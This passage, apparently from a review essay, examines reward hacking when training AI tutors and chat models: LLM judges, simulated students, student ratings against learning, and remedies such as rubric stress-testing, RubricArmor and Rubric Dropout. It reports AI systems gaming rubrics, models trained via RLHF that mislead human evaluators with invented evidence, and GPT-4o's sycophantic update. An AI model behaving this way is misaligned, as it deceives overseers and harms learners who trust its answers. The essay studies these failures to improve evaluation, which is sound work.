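Removing the veto lowered the safety score by 1.34 points but left the two teaching scores almost unchanged, so a developer who checked only the teaching scores would have missed the drop in safety.

The paper is inconsistent about what the final reward contained. It attributes the disappearance of early diagnoses partly to scores for teaching strategy and group management, but those are the names of its evaluation measures, and its training rubric doesn't list them. If they were also part of the reward, the evaluation partly reused scores the tutor had trained on.

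He and colleagues also planted a mistake in one simulated student out of four and checked whether the tutor could correct it. The tutor succeeded 88.5 percent of the time, compared with 81.5 percent for GPT-4o. A correction counted if the student admitted the error in its next turn and revised its statement, so a simulated student that gives in easily would inflate both figures.

This is the only one of the four training studies here in which real students used the tutor. Two hundred medical students tried it and other models, and rated it 8.61 out of 10 on average, against 8.42 for OpenAI's o3, but they rated o3 higher for the experience of interacting with it. Three experts in medical education also rated the tutor above o3, by 8.73 to 8.41. The ratings suggest that people found the tutor useful, but the researchers did not test what the students had learned, and they say that longer trials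 are needed to measure it.

### Eight scores and a gate

*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides teaching quality into more parts. Its judge gives a mathematics dialogue separate scores for accuracy, leakage control, completeness, managing the pupil's mental load, Socratic guidance (teaching through questions), encouraging reflection, adapting to the pupil, and emotional support. A *gate* sets every score to zero if the tutor doesn't finish the lesson. Without a check like this, a tutor could earn points for asking patient, encouraging questions that don't help the pupil reach a solution.

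The eight scores vary by different amounts. If leakage control ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 within a group of dialogues and adaptation only from 0.5 to 0.7, leakage control would dominate a simple average. Chang and colleagues therefore calculate a separate advantage for each dimension and average the eight. They first round each score to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 so that tiny differences don't count.

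The table shows what happened as they added these parts to the training of their tutor, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The scores are out of 100.

| Version of the tutor | Average of all eight | Leakage control | Socratic guidance | Reflection | Rounds per dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.6 | 63.8 | 79.1 | 50.0 | 5.3 |
| After imitating example lessons | 81.5 | 75.9 | 84.2 | 57.9 | 6.8 |
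| Plus reinforcement learning | 88.6 | 74.1 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 16.7 |
| Plus separate advantages | 91.0 | 84.7 | 92.8 | 92.4 | 16.4 |
| Plus rounding | 92.1 | 84.7 | 93.3 | 94.0 | 15.0 |
| Plus a penalty for length | 92.9 | 89.3 | 88.6 | 95.0 | 6.9 |

Plain reinforcement learning made the lessons more than twice as long. Longer lessons give a tutor more chances to ask questions and prompt reflection, and the scores for both rose. The average score improved by 7 points while leakage control got slightly worse, a decline that the average alone would have hidden. Calculating separate advantages then improved leakage control by more than 10 points.

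The penalty for length is mild. Suppose a lesson scores 0.76 on one dimension, which rounds to 0.7. The penalty can reduce only the part above 0.6, the lower edge of that band, and it multiplies this part by 0.98 for each turn beyond the shortest completed lesson in the group. For a lesson ten turns longer, the score becomes

0.6 + 0.1 × 0.98¹⁰ = 0.68.

Yet adding this penalty cut the average lesson from 15.0 to 6.9 rounds, probably because rounding produces many ties. When lessons tie on quality, they differ only in length, and dividing by the spread turns even a gap of 0.02 into a large one. The shorter lessons lost some points for guidance, but the average score still rose, which suggests that the extra length wasn't essential to good teaching.

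All the scores in the table come from the training judge, so they are weak evidence of better teaching. None of the versions removes the gate, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gate prevents incomplete lessons from earning points.

Chang and colleagues had another model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, score the tutor before and after training. The average score rose from 69.1 to 84.2, a slightly larger gain than the training judge gave. This is reassuring, but the training judge was trained on labels from Gemini-3-Pro, an earlier model in the same family, so the two judges may share weaknesses. Reflection improved most, from 37.0 to 82.6, while Socratic guidance rose only from 73.1 to 77.3. The criteria for reflection include asking the pupil to explain or check her reasoning and summarising the method at the end, both of which a tutor can learn to do out of habit.

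Experienced teachers also compared complete dialogues without knowing which model had produced them. They preferred the trained tutor to the untrained one by 64 to 31 percent of comparisons, so training probably made the lessons look better. But they preferred GPT-5.1 to the trained tutor by 52 to 38 percent. Gemini-3.1-Pro also scored GPT-5.1 slightly higher, whereas the judge used in training scored the trained tutor higher, by 92.9 to 91.8. Training may have raised the tutor's score with that judge more than it raised the quality that teachers see.

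The same study casts doubt on the teaching scores in the earlier table. On 300 pairs of dialogues that teachers had compared, PEARL's judge matched the teachers' choices 82.0 percent of the time, while MathTutorBench's reward model matched them only 50.7 percent of the time, which is close to chance. The reward model may work better on single replies than on whole dialogues, and the comparison comes from the developers of a competing judge. Still, the reward model's scores are weak evidence that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tutors taught better.

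### Whether simulated students respond as real ones do

The survey *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) warns that if a simulated student is easy to exploit, training can reward the wrong teaching without anyone noticing. It also notes that a simulator can sound realistic but react unrealistically to help. The reaction matters more for training than how the simulator sounds, because the tutor learns which kinds of help change the student's answer.

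Chang and colleagues tested how realistic their simulator sounded. They took 1,000 points in real tutoring conversations and had the simulator write the student's next message. Experts who saw this message beside the real one identified the simulated one 61.8 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. They spotted two older simulators only slightly more often, at 63.3 and 65.3 percent. All three sound fairly natural for one message, but the test doesn't show whether a simulated student gets stuck on the same things as a real student, or for as long.

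The simulated students seem unusually composed, which gives some reason to doubt that they are realistic. According to Gemini-3.1-Pro, 65.7 percent of the new simulator's turns contained a correct attempt and only 4.5 percent an incorrect one. The student monitored its own thinking in 54.2 percent of turns and showed frustration or disengagement in 2.9 percent. Frustration never appeared in the two older simulators. However, the comparison doesn't include the same counts for real children.

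The trained tutor also outscored the untrained tutor with the two older simulated students, by 11.0 and 14.9 points, so it hadn't just learned the quirks of one simulator. However, all three students are language models, and the scores again appear to come from the training judge.

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used records of real people to train 60 simulators, each to imitate a particular chess player, learner of English or mathematics student. They measured *fidelity* (how well a simulator reproduces the person's own answers, including mistakes) and *responsiveness* (how often it changes a wrong answer to the right one after reading a tutor's guidance). For comparison, they gave GPT-5.4 a description of each person and asked it to imitate that person.

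| Subject | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Fidelity, trained simulator | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, trained simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.232 | 0.515 | 0.719 | 0.907 |
| English writing | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.595 | 0.642 |
| Mathematics | 0.612 | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.918 |

Prompting a strong model to act like a particular learner can work badly. In chess, GPT-5.4 chose the player's actual move less than a quarter of the time. The difference between the prompted model and the trained simulator was much smaller in mathematics. Even the trained simulator failed to predict which of four options the student chose more than a third of the time.

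Responsiveness is scored against the correct answer rather than what the person did next, so it doesn't measure realism. A simulated student that accepted every correction would score perfectly, while an accurate imitation of a stubborn or confused pupil would score low. In chess and mathematics, language models wrote the guidance for these tests, so the original players and students never saw it. Yang and colleagues chose this measure because a simulator that ignores guidance is useless for rewarding tutors. That is a good reason, but it doesn't show that a real student would correct 92 percent of her mathematical errors after reading one explanation.

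A simulated student that learns too easily is also a poor test of teaching. If any explanation, good or bad, led the student to the right answer 92 percent of the time, all eight explanations would succeed in about half of GRPO groups of eight, and the tutor would learn nothing from those groups. In the others, it would learn from random failures. An overly responsive student also strengthens the incentive to leak answers, since naming the answer is the most reliable guidance.

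### A chess tutor rated by players

Yang and colleagues then used a simulator to train a chess tutor. The tutor comments on a player's mistake, the simulated player chooses a new move, and a chess engine measures how much better the new move is. They compared this tutor with its version before reinforcement learning and with a tutor trained the same way but using GPT-5.4 as the simulated player. Eight competitive players gave 74 sets of ratings without knowing which tutor was which.

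| Reward | Comments without a misleading error | Guidance (1–5) | Personalisation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as the player | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained simulator, with two extra checks | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The extra checks make it hard to say how much the simulator contributed. One lowers the reward for comments that misdescribe the board, and the other raises it for comments in the intended teaching style. The largest gains were in players' ratings of accuracy and personalisation, which are close to what these checks measure. On guidance, the trained simulator's advantage over GPT-5.4 was only 0.23 points. Yang and colleagues argue that the gains should still be credited to the simulator because both checks read its internal representations, which GPT-5.4 doesn't make available. That is a practical advantage, but it doesn't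 show that the simulated player's reactions were more realistic. Showing that would require testing the same two checks with another simulated player, or the trained simulator without the checks.

With GPT-5.4 as the player, the share of accurate comments was slightly lower with reinforcement learning than without it. The difference is about three comments out of 74, which is too small to conclude that the reward did harm. The players also served as expert judges of the tutors' comments, and nobody tested whether the comments improved anyone's chess.

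### What the researchers observed and what they assumed

Real people had some part in three of the four training studies, but in none of them did the researchers measure learning.

| Study | What the researchers observed | What remains an assumption | What real people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues | Leakage and a simulated student's success at different penalties | Success with the transcript in view reflects understanding | Nothing |
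| He and colleagues | Two reward hacks, and better scores and ratings after the reward was rebuilt | A tutor that people rate highly also teaches them more | 200 medical students used and rated tutors, and three experts rated dialogues |
| Chang and colleagues | Higher scores from two judges, and teachers' preferences | Real pupils would respond to the tutor as simulated ones do | Teachers compared dialogues, and experts tried to spot simulated students |
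| Yang and colleagues | How well simulators match people's recorded answers, and players' ratings of a tutor | Real students accept corrections as readily as simulated ones | 60 people's past work served as data, and eight players rated comments |

The gap extends beyond these four studies. Adak and colleagues examined 88 studies of tutoring with language models, mostly from 2022 to August 2026. Researchers evaluated the quality of the teaching in 77 of them, but measured a later result for the learner or the task in only 34. Only nine studies followed the whole path from an estimate of what the learner knows, to a teaching decision based on that estimate, to a later result.

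## Studies with real learners and human raters

A developer who distrusts LLM judges can ask students to rate the lessons instead. A tutoring app could put a thumbs-up button under every lesson and train on the clicks. That would help only if the lessons students like most are also the ones that teach them most. There is far more evidence on this question from university teaching than from AI tutors, because universities have collected student ratings for over a century.

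### Learning more and feeling it less

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching the same physics to 149 Harvard students. The researchers randomly split the students into two groups for two consecutive classes. In the first class, one group tried to solve problems in small teams before the instructor explained the solution. The other group listened to a polished lecture in which a second instructor solved the same problems. In the second class, the groups swapped methods. Both methods used the same slides, handouts and solutions.

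At the end of each class, the students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class". They then took a twelve-question test written by a researcher who hadn't seen the teaching materials.

Students in the active classes scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test than students in the lecture classes, but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. If both measures are roughly normally distributed, the average student in an active class would rank near the 68th percentile of a lecture class on the test and near the 29th on self-rated learning. A developer who used these ratings to choose between the two methods would have chosen the lecture.

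Deslauriers and colleagues think the students mistook effort for failure. Of the 17 students they interviewed, 15 called the active classes disjointed and 14 mentioned frustration or confusion. Students who rated the instructor as effective felt they had learned more, by 0.51 standard deviations. Once the analysis controlled for that rating, the teaching method had no significant effect on how much students felt they had learned. In the interviews, students mainly used "effective" to mean clear, organised and smooth.

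The decorated draft of the fraction lesson is smooth in this sense, because "we flip it and multiply" is easy to follow. Its closing question, "Can you say in your own words why we flip?", may make a pupil realise that she doesn't know. An LLM judge gives three points for that question, but the pupil may rate the lesson lower because of it. The tutors in the previous section learned to withhold answers because an LLM judge rewarded it, whereas training on pupils' approval could reward giving the answers.

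The experiment compared two teaching methods, so it doesn't show that students who felt they learned more than their classmates actually learned less. Students who knew more physics beforehand judged their own learning somewhat more accurately. The result also varies between groups of students. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, another randomised crossover trial, students felt they learned more in the active sessions. These students had already completed a degree and a year of medical school, which may have made them better judges, though their preference didn't depend on their earlier academic results.

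A survey of whole courses agrees more closely with the Harvard result. According to *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5 percent of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 percent in classes with little. The students were not randomly assigned, so the courses may have differed in other ways.

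In a later course, an instructor spent 20 minutes near the start presenting evidence that active learning works and explaining that a smooth lecture can make students feel they have learned more than they have. At the end of the semester, 75 percent of students said the talk had helped them feel more favourable towards the method. There was no comparison group, but if the effect is real, a tutor that told pupils their confusion was a sign of learning might also raise its ratings, even when its explanations were simply confusing.

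### Ratings and later grades

A test straight after class can't measure what students will be able to use later. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, followed students at the United States Air Force Academy from introductory calculus into the mathematics, science and engineering courses that build on it.

The academy suits this kind of study unusually well because it assigns students to professors at random, so the best students can't pick the best teachers. All calculus students take the same exams, and the professors divide the marking by question, so a lenient professor can't do much to raise their own class's grades. Everyone must then take the later courses, including students who struggled with calculus or plan to study the humanities.

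Carrell and West estimated each professor's *value added*, meaning how much better or worse the professor's students did than their backgrounds would predict. They estimated it separately for calculus and for the later courses, then compared the professors' ranks on both measures with their ranks in student ratings.

| Professors' ranks compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Student ratings and value added in calculus | 0.36 |
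| Student ratings and value added in later courses | −0.31 |
| Value added in calculus and in later courses | −0.68 |

The professor whose students did worst in later courses came sixth in the ratings and seventh for results in calculus.

The last row gives a reason for caution about replacing a judge with an exam. The calculus exam was the same for everyone and fairly marked, but it predicted later success no better than the ratings did. Professors saw the exam in advance, and Carrell and West speculate that the less experienced ones taught more closely to it, while the senior ones covered the subject more broadly. This fits their data, in which associate and full professors were 0.69 standard deviations below lecturers in value added for calculus and 0.70 above them for later courses.

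Having a professor one standard deviation better raised a student's results by only about 0.05 standard deviations, in calculus or in later courses. The differences above sound larger because they compare professors with one another.

The correlation of −0.68 also looks too strong. It comes from noisy estimates for individual professors, which Carrell and West had adjusted towards the average. Their model also gives a direct estimate of the covariance between the two kinds of value added, −0.0004. Dividing that by the product of the two standard deviations, 0.052 and 0.050, gives a correlation of only about −0.15, and the covariance isn't statistically different from zero. It is safer to conclude that success in teaching for the calculus exam didn't carry over than that it did harm. In an earlier version of the study, which covered more subjects, Carrell and West were similarly cautious about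 ratings, calling them poor predictors of later achievement.

Benton and Li (2019), in *Judging the Credibility of Quantitative Student Ratings of Instruction Research*, object that Carrell and West begin by claiming, without evidence, that professors can win better ratings by inflating grades or cutting content. The objection is fair, since nothing in the data shows any professor doing so, but it does not undermine the main result. Shared marking largely rules out easy grading in calculus, and the ratings still failed to identify the professors whose students did well later. Carrell and West's study shows that ratings and lasting learning can diverge even if nobody is trying to game the ratings.

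### Ninety-seven comparisons

One academy may be unusual, but researchers have compared ratings with exam results at many other institutions. In a *multisection study*, several instructors teach separate sections of the same course, usually with a common exam. The researcher correlates the sections' average ratings with their average exam results. Cohen estimated this correlation at 0.43 in a 1981 meta-analysis, and supporters of student ratings relied on the result for decades.

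*Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) collected 97 such studies and concluded that small samples had inflated the earlier figure. A correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant with five sections, but only 0.14 with 190. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will tend to report very large correlations. Two of the 97 studies had five psychology sections each and found correlations of 0.89 and −0.80. The largest study had 190 sections and found 0.04.

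| Studies | Average correlation | After correcting for small-study effects |
|---|---|---|
| All 97 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| The 34 that allowed for students' prior knowledge or ability | 0.16 | −0.06 |

Suppose a department keeps the highest-rated of 16 instructors, and that ratings and results are normally distributed. With a correlation of 0.43 between the two, that instructor's section would score on average 0.76 standard deviations above the typical section. With a correlation of 0.12, the advantage would be 0.21, and with no correlation, choosing by rating would be no better than choosing at random.

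Uttl and colleagues conclude that students don't learn more from highly rated professors, but the evidence doesn't quite rule out a weak link. In the 34 studies that adjusted for students' ability, different corrections gave correlations between −0.06 and 0.08, and almost none of the studies assigned students to sections at random. The studies also measured learning with exams at the end of the same course, which the Air Force results suggest can be a poor measure of lasting learning.

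*Do course evaluations truly reflect student learning?* (Beleche, Fairris and Marks, 2012) defends ratings with better data than most studies. The students took a common, high-stakes, centrally marked test, and the researchers matched each student's ratings to her result, taking an earlier test into account. They found a small but robust positive association. In Uttl and colleagues' data, the correlation is 0.21 across 82 sections. Taken at face value, that leaves about 96 percent of the variation in results unexplained, so an optimiser would have plenty of ways to raise ratings without raising learning.

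*Student evaluations of teaching do not reflect student learning* examined 160 courses at a veterinary school between 2018 and 2022 and found that courses with higher median grades tended to get higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.35. Better teaching could raise both grades and ratings, but so could generous marking. For an AI tutor, the equivalent would be praising pupils' work more than it deserves.

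In *Robust Support for New Student (SEEQ-S) and Teacher (TEEQ-S) Teaching Effectiveness Instruments*, Marsh, Knoester and colleagues (2026) had 17,049 secondary-school students rate their teachers on fifteen aspects of teaching. Students who gave higher ratings also tended to feel they had grown more, but both measures are perceptions and neither tests learning. Marsh and colleagues designed the questionnaire to give teachers feedback and advise against using it to judge them.

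A weak measure can be useful to someone who interprets it and still be a bad reward. A teacher who reads that her explanations feel rushed can think about whether it's true and what to do about it. Marsh and colleagues cite earlier research in which instructors who received ratings improved in the areas they had targeted, especially when they also had a short consultation. GRPO makes whatever earned the higher rating more likely, with no step for interpreting the rating, which leaves it open to reward hacking.

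### Help during practice, and the exam afterwards

A chatbot can widen the gap between performance and learning by doing the student's work. Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the pupils practised and then took an exam without help.

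During practice, one group had only their books and notes. A second could also use GPT-4 through an ordinary chat interface. The third had a version of GPT-4 that was given the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints and hold back the answer.

| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with books only | Unaided exam, compared with books only |
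|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gives hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The practice score resembles the success score that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used to train their tutor, which measured whether a simulated student could solve the problem with the conversation still in view. On the practice score, the ordinary chatbot was clearly better than books. But the exam showed that it had made the pupils worse at mathematics on their own, probably because many of them had used it to get answers.

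The hints prevented most of the harm, which supports penalising answer leakage. But although practice scores more than doubled, exam results didn't improve, so a developer who trained on practice scores would have greatly overestimated the benefit.

Asking the pupils wouldn't have exposed the problem either. Those with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had done worse, and those who received hints thought they had done better than they had. The Turkish pupils overestimated what they gained from an easy method, which is the opposite of the Harvard students' mistake about a difficult one.

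Other trials have found real gains. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a crossover trial that compared an AI tutor with active classes for 194 students in another Harvard physics course. Kestin and Miller had both worked on the 2019 experiment. The median learning gain with the tutor was more than twice that of the class, and students spent less time on the material. They also reported feeling more engaged and motivated with the tutor, so the method that taught more was also the one they liked more.

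The researchers planned the sequence of each of the tutor's lessons and supplied worked solutions, so the model didn't have to find the answers itself. It also wasn't trained to raise students' ratings. The agreement between enjoyment and learning was therefore found with one carefully designed tutor, and might not hold for a tutor optimised for students' enjoyment.

A 2025 trial by Google and Eedi, a British tutoring platform, tested LearnLM with 165 pupils at five UK secondary schools. LearnLM is the specialised model that rarely gave answers away but barely raised a simulated student's solve rate. In the trial, human tutors checked every message it drafted and approved about three quarters with little or no editing. After this supervised tutoring, pupils solved 66.2 percent of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7 percent after tutoring by humans alone.

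The two LearnLM results are hard to compare directly because the versions may have differed and people supervised LearnLM in the schools. Still, they give some reason to think that the test with a simulated student underestimated the value of LearnLM's hints. A developer who relied on the simulation alone might have dropped a tutor that helps real pupils.

All three trials tested students soon after teaching them. The Turkish exam came directly after practice, and Kestin and colleagues tested students right after each lesson. There is little data on whether pupils can still divide by a fraction a month later, and the Air Force data show that the delay before testing can change which teaching method appears most effective.

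### Raters who approve wrong answers

Researchers in the classroom studies measured something close to the target, but they did not search for lessons that students would rate highly. Chatbot training routinely involves such a search. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the policy is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The simulated robot that held its gripper in front of the camera was an early case of a policy fooling a human evaluator.

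In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models to answer questions about long passages and solve programming problems. Both tasks had known answers, but the training used rewards that stood in for human approval. The researchers then gave people a few minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, and checked whether those judgments were right.

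Training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate overall. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18.3 points on the programming problems. On the reading questions, the trained model selected or invented evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and more of them passed the simple tests a person might try.

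Because the tasks had answer keys, this experiment could both use an optimiser and measure the target directly, which the classroom studies couldn't do. It is strong evidence that human approval can be hacked in much the same way as an LLM judge's. The evaluators had little time, and more careful ones would have caught more errors. But people who rate answers for a living also work quickly, and a chatbot user may take only seconds to give a thumbs-up.

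Pupils are in a weaker position than these evaluators. A person checking a program can run it, but a pupil learning why the fraction rule holds doesn't yet know enough to notice that "we flip it" explains nothing. A teacher would do better. The educators in Kadir's comparison, for instance, clearly preferred the tutor that made pupils attempt a problem before it gave a hint. "Human feedback" can come from pupils or teachers, and for a tutor that choice probably matters more than the choice between people and a good LLM judge.

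### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. OpenAI published two accounts of what happened.

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (29 April 2025), OpenAI wrote that the model's answers had become supportive but insincere because the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

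The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), describes the training. OpenAI combines several reward signals and weights each one. For this update, it added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and made changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' clicks can favour agreeable answers.

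Before the release, the update generally did well in offline tests, which use prepared questions rather than live users. People also seemed to like it in an *A/B test*, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. But some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, so the testers had no test results to support their concern. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

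The A/B test was a poor second check because it measured the same thing as the new reward. If people click the thumbs-up on flattery, a model trained on those clicks will do well in a test of what people like. Expert testing differed most from the reward, and only the expert testers suggested that something was wrong.

OpenAI rolled back the model after users complained. OpenAI wrote in its second account that the model had not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. It first changed the model's standing instructions to limit the behaviour, then restored an earlier version. It promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics look good.

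This case involved a deployed model and feedback from real users, but no controlled comparison. OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't published results for the same update without the clicks. Its account of the cause is therefore a plausible judgement by the people with the best access to the evidence. It also didn't report the update's longer-run effects on users, which correspond to exam results in a teaching study.

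In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had people discuss personal conflicts with either a sycophantic model or one that was less inclined to agree. After talking to the sycophantic model, people were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. The researchers did not train a model on these ratings, but doing so would have favoured the sycophantic model despite its effect on how people handled their conflicts.

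## Trials of remedies: changing the rubric, the judge and the checks

OpenAI could undo its GPT-4o update by restoring an earlier version of the model, but a developer who wants to keep training has to change whatever rewarded the bad behaviour. Most remedies researchers have tried change the rubric or the judge. Others leave both alone and try to identify when to stop training.

### Criteria for faults, and criteria added later

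Most rubrics reward what an answer contains, so an answer can ramble or make mistakes without losing points. One remedy is to add criteria with negative weights. RIFL, a training method from *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), adds a fixed set of criteria that penalise known faults.

A negative criterion helps only if the judge can recognise the fault it penalises. The fraction rubric gained one earlier, "gives the rule in place of a reason", with a weight of −3. With the careful judge, it widens the plain draft's lead from 0.08 to 0.27. But the lenient judge accepts the heading "Why it works" as an explanation, so it would not apply the penalty, and the decorated draft would still score 1.00.

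The wording of a criterion matters too. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) reproduce a HealthBench criterion that takes 5 points from advice on neck pain that "does not advise on seeking professional help" if certain symptoms appear or get worse. A policy can avoid the loss by adding a sentence, so in practice the criterion is another reward for a safety disclaimer.

Negative criteria also cover only the faults that somebody has thought of. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) instead adds criteria during training, by comparing the policy's answers with reference answers. If a policy began to write decorated fraction lessons, a comparison with the plain draft might produce the criterion "gives a reason that still holds when the numbers change". This can catch unforeseen faults, but only after the policy has started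 to produce them. It also depends on the model that makes the comparison, since a lenient one might decide that the plain draft needed more headings.

### Attacking a rubric before training

A developer can look for loopholes before training by asking a model to exploit the rubric. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) did this with 169 tasks. Each task calls for a definite answer that the supplied documents don't support, so an honest response has to point this out. Each task also has a certificate, which lists what an answer may and may not claim.

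In the test, a model first writes a rubric from the question and the documents, without seeing the certificate. Claude Opus 5 then reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as highly as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 uses the rubric to score this answer and an honest one. Finally, Opus 5 checks the attacking answer against the certificate. The rubric counts as exploited if the attacking answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

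One task was to give the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain Covid-19 outcomes. The documents contained no prevention trials, so they gave no basis for any number. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", treating the lack of trials as proof of no effect. The attacking answer gave that figure and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

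Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 of the tasks, and the attacker exploited 8 to 26 percent of them, depending on the model. On 45 tasks chosen for difficulty, the range was 36 to 98 percent. The attacker never exploited rubrics based on the certificates on those 45 tasks, so a rubric can withstand this attack. But whoever writes such a rubric must already know the honest answer, and there is no certificate for a subjective goal such as good teaching.

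A simpler fix is to tell the model to write rubrics that reward faithful use of the evidence. With this instruction, the exploitation rate on the 45 hard tasks fell from 36 to 22 percent for Opus 5, from 42 to 36 percent for GPT-5.6-sol and from 67 to 49 percent for Sonnet 5. The first two drops could be due to chance, and the third is borderline significant. Qin and colleagues didn't check whether the new rubrics had also become too generous to noncommittal answers.

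The rates depend heavily on which model checks the certificate. With the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, the exploitation rate was 33 percent with Opus 5, 67 percent with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76 percent with GPT-5.6-sol. The test is therefore better at finding particular loopholes than at certifying a rubric as safe. It also uses a prompted attacker, so it doesn't show how often a policy in training would find the same loopholes.

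### One criterion rewritten

The criterion "Explains why the rule holds" leaves it almost entirely to the judge to decide what counts as an explanation. A checkable version has to state what the explanation should contain. Judges often credit a compound criterion when an answer meets only part of it, so the new version divides the five points among three criteria.

| New criterion | Weight | Plain draft | Decorated draft |
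|---|---|---|---|
| Says that 4 ÷ 2/3 asks how many pieces of size 2/3 fit into 4 | 1 | yes | no |
| Shows, by counting thirds, that one whole holds 3/2 pieces | 2 | yes | no |
| Uses the 3/2 pieces in each whole to explain why the answer is 4 × 3/2 | 2 | yes | no |

The decorated draft never mentions thirds, so even a lenient judge should struggle to find them there. If the judge applies the new criteria correctly, the decorated draft drops from 12 points to 7 and the plain draft stays at 8.

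But this draft also earns all five points:

> 4 ÷ 2/3 is the number of pieces of size 2/3 that fit into 4. One whole is 3 thirds and each piece is 2 thirds, so one whole holds 3/2 pieces. Four wholes hold 4 × 3/2 = 6 pieces. That's why dividing always makes a number bigger.

The last sentence is false, as dividing 4 by 2 shows, and students may remember the misconception longer than the rule. A negative criterion could penalise that sentence, but another false one could replace it.

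The new criteria also reject some good lessons. A teacher could ask which number, multiplied by 2/3, gives 4, and show that multiplying by 3/2 undoes multiplying by 2/3. That explanation is sound but earns none of the five points. The developer could add "or gives another valid argument", but the judge would then have to decide what counts as valid, which the rewrite was meant to avoid. However precise the criteria are, they describe only the lesson, not what the pupil learned.

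### Repairing the loopholes automatically

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automate this kind of rewriting in *Rubric Armor*. Their method, RubricArmor, has a model write an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. A second copy of the model, which can't see the rubric, confirms that the defect is real. A third copy revises the rubric, and the program keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewing model approves. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

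The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote in a single attempt gave the better answer a higher score 70.1 percent of the time, compared with 74.0 percent for the best competing method and 77.1 percent for RubricArmor. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7 percent when the model only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers.

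Yang and colleagues also trained three small policies with the rubrics. The table shows how often each policy's answers beat a baseline model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general requests, after a correction for length.

| Policy | Before training | Rubrics written in one attempt | Best competing method | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6% | 18.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 32.4% | 33.6% |
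| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 42.2% | 42.4% |

The policies improved, but this is indirect evidence about reward hacking, because nobody tracked whether a reference score fell during training while the reward rose. The training judge was GPT-4.1-mini and the benchmark's judge was GPT-4.1, so they may share weaknesses. The same model also served as attacker, confirming judge and reviser, so a defect it can't detect would survive every round. For example, if it accepted "we flip it and multiply" as an explanation of the rule, more rounds would not fix the fraction rubric.

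### Rubric Dropout

A developer can make each criterion a less dependable source of reward instead of improving it. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step. They reason that a policy that has learned to satisfy "well organised" with a fixed set of headings gets no reward for them when that criterion is missing. The idea comes from dropout in neural networks, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them.

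For each criterion k, let m_k be 1 if the criterion stays in at this step and 0 if it is left out. With weights w_k, and g_k equal to 1 when the judge credits the criterion, the reward is

masked reward = sum of m_k w_k g_k / sum of m_k w_k.

The method always keeps at least three criteria, so it could drop only one of the fraction rubric's original four. The next table shows the careful judge's scores.

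| Criterion left out | Plain draft | Decorated draft |
|---|---|---|
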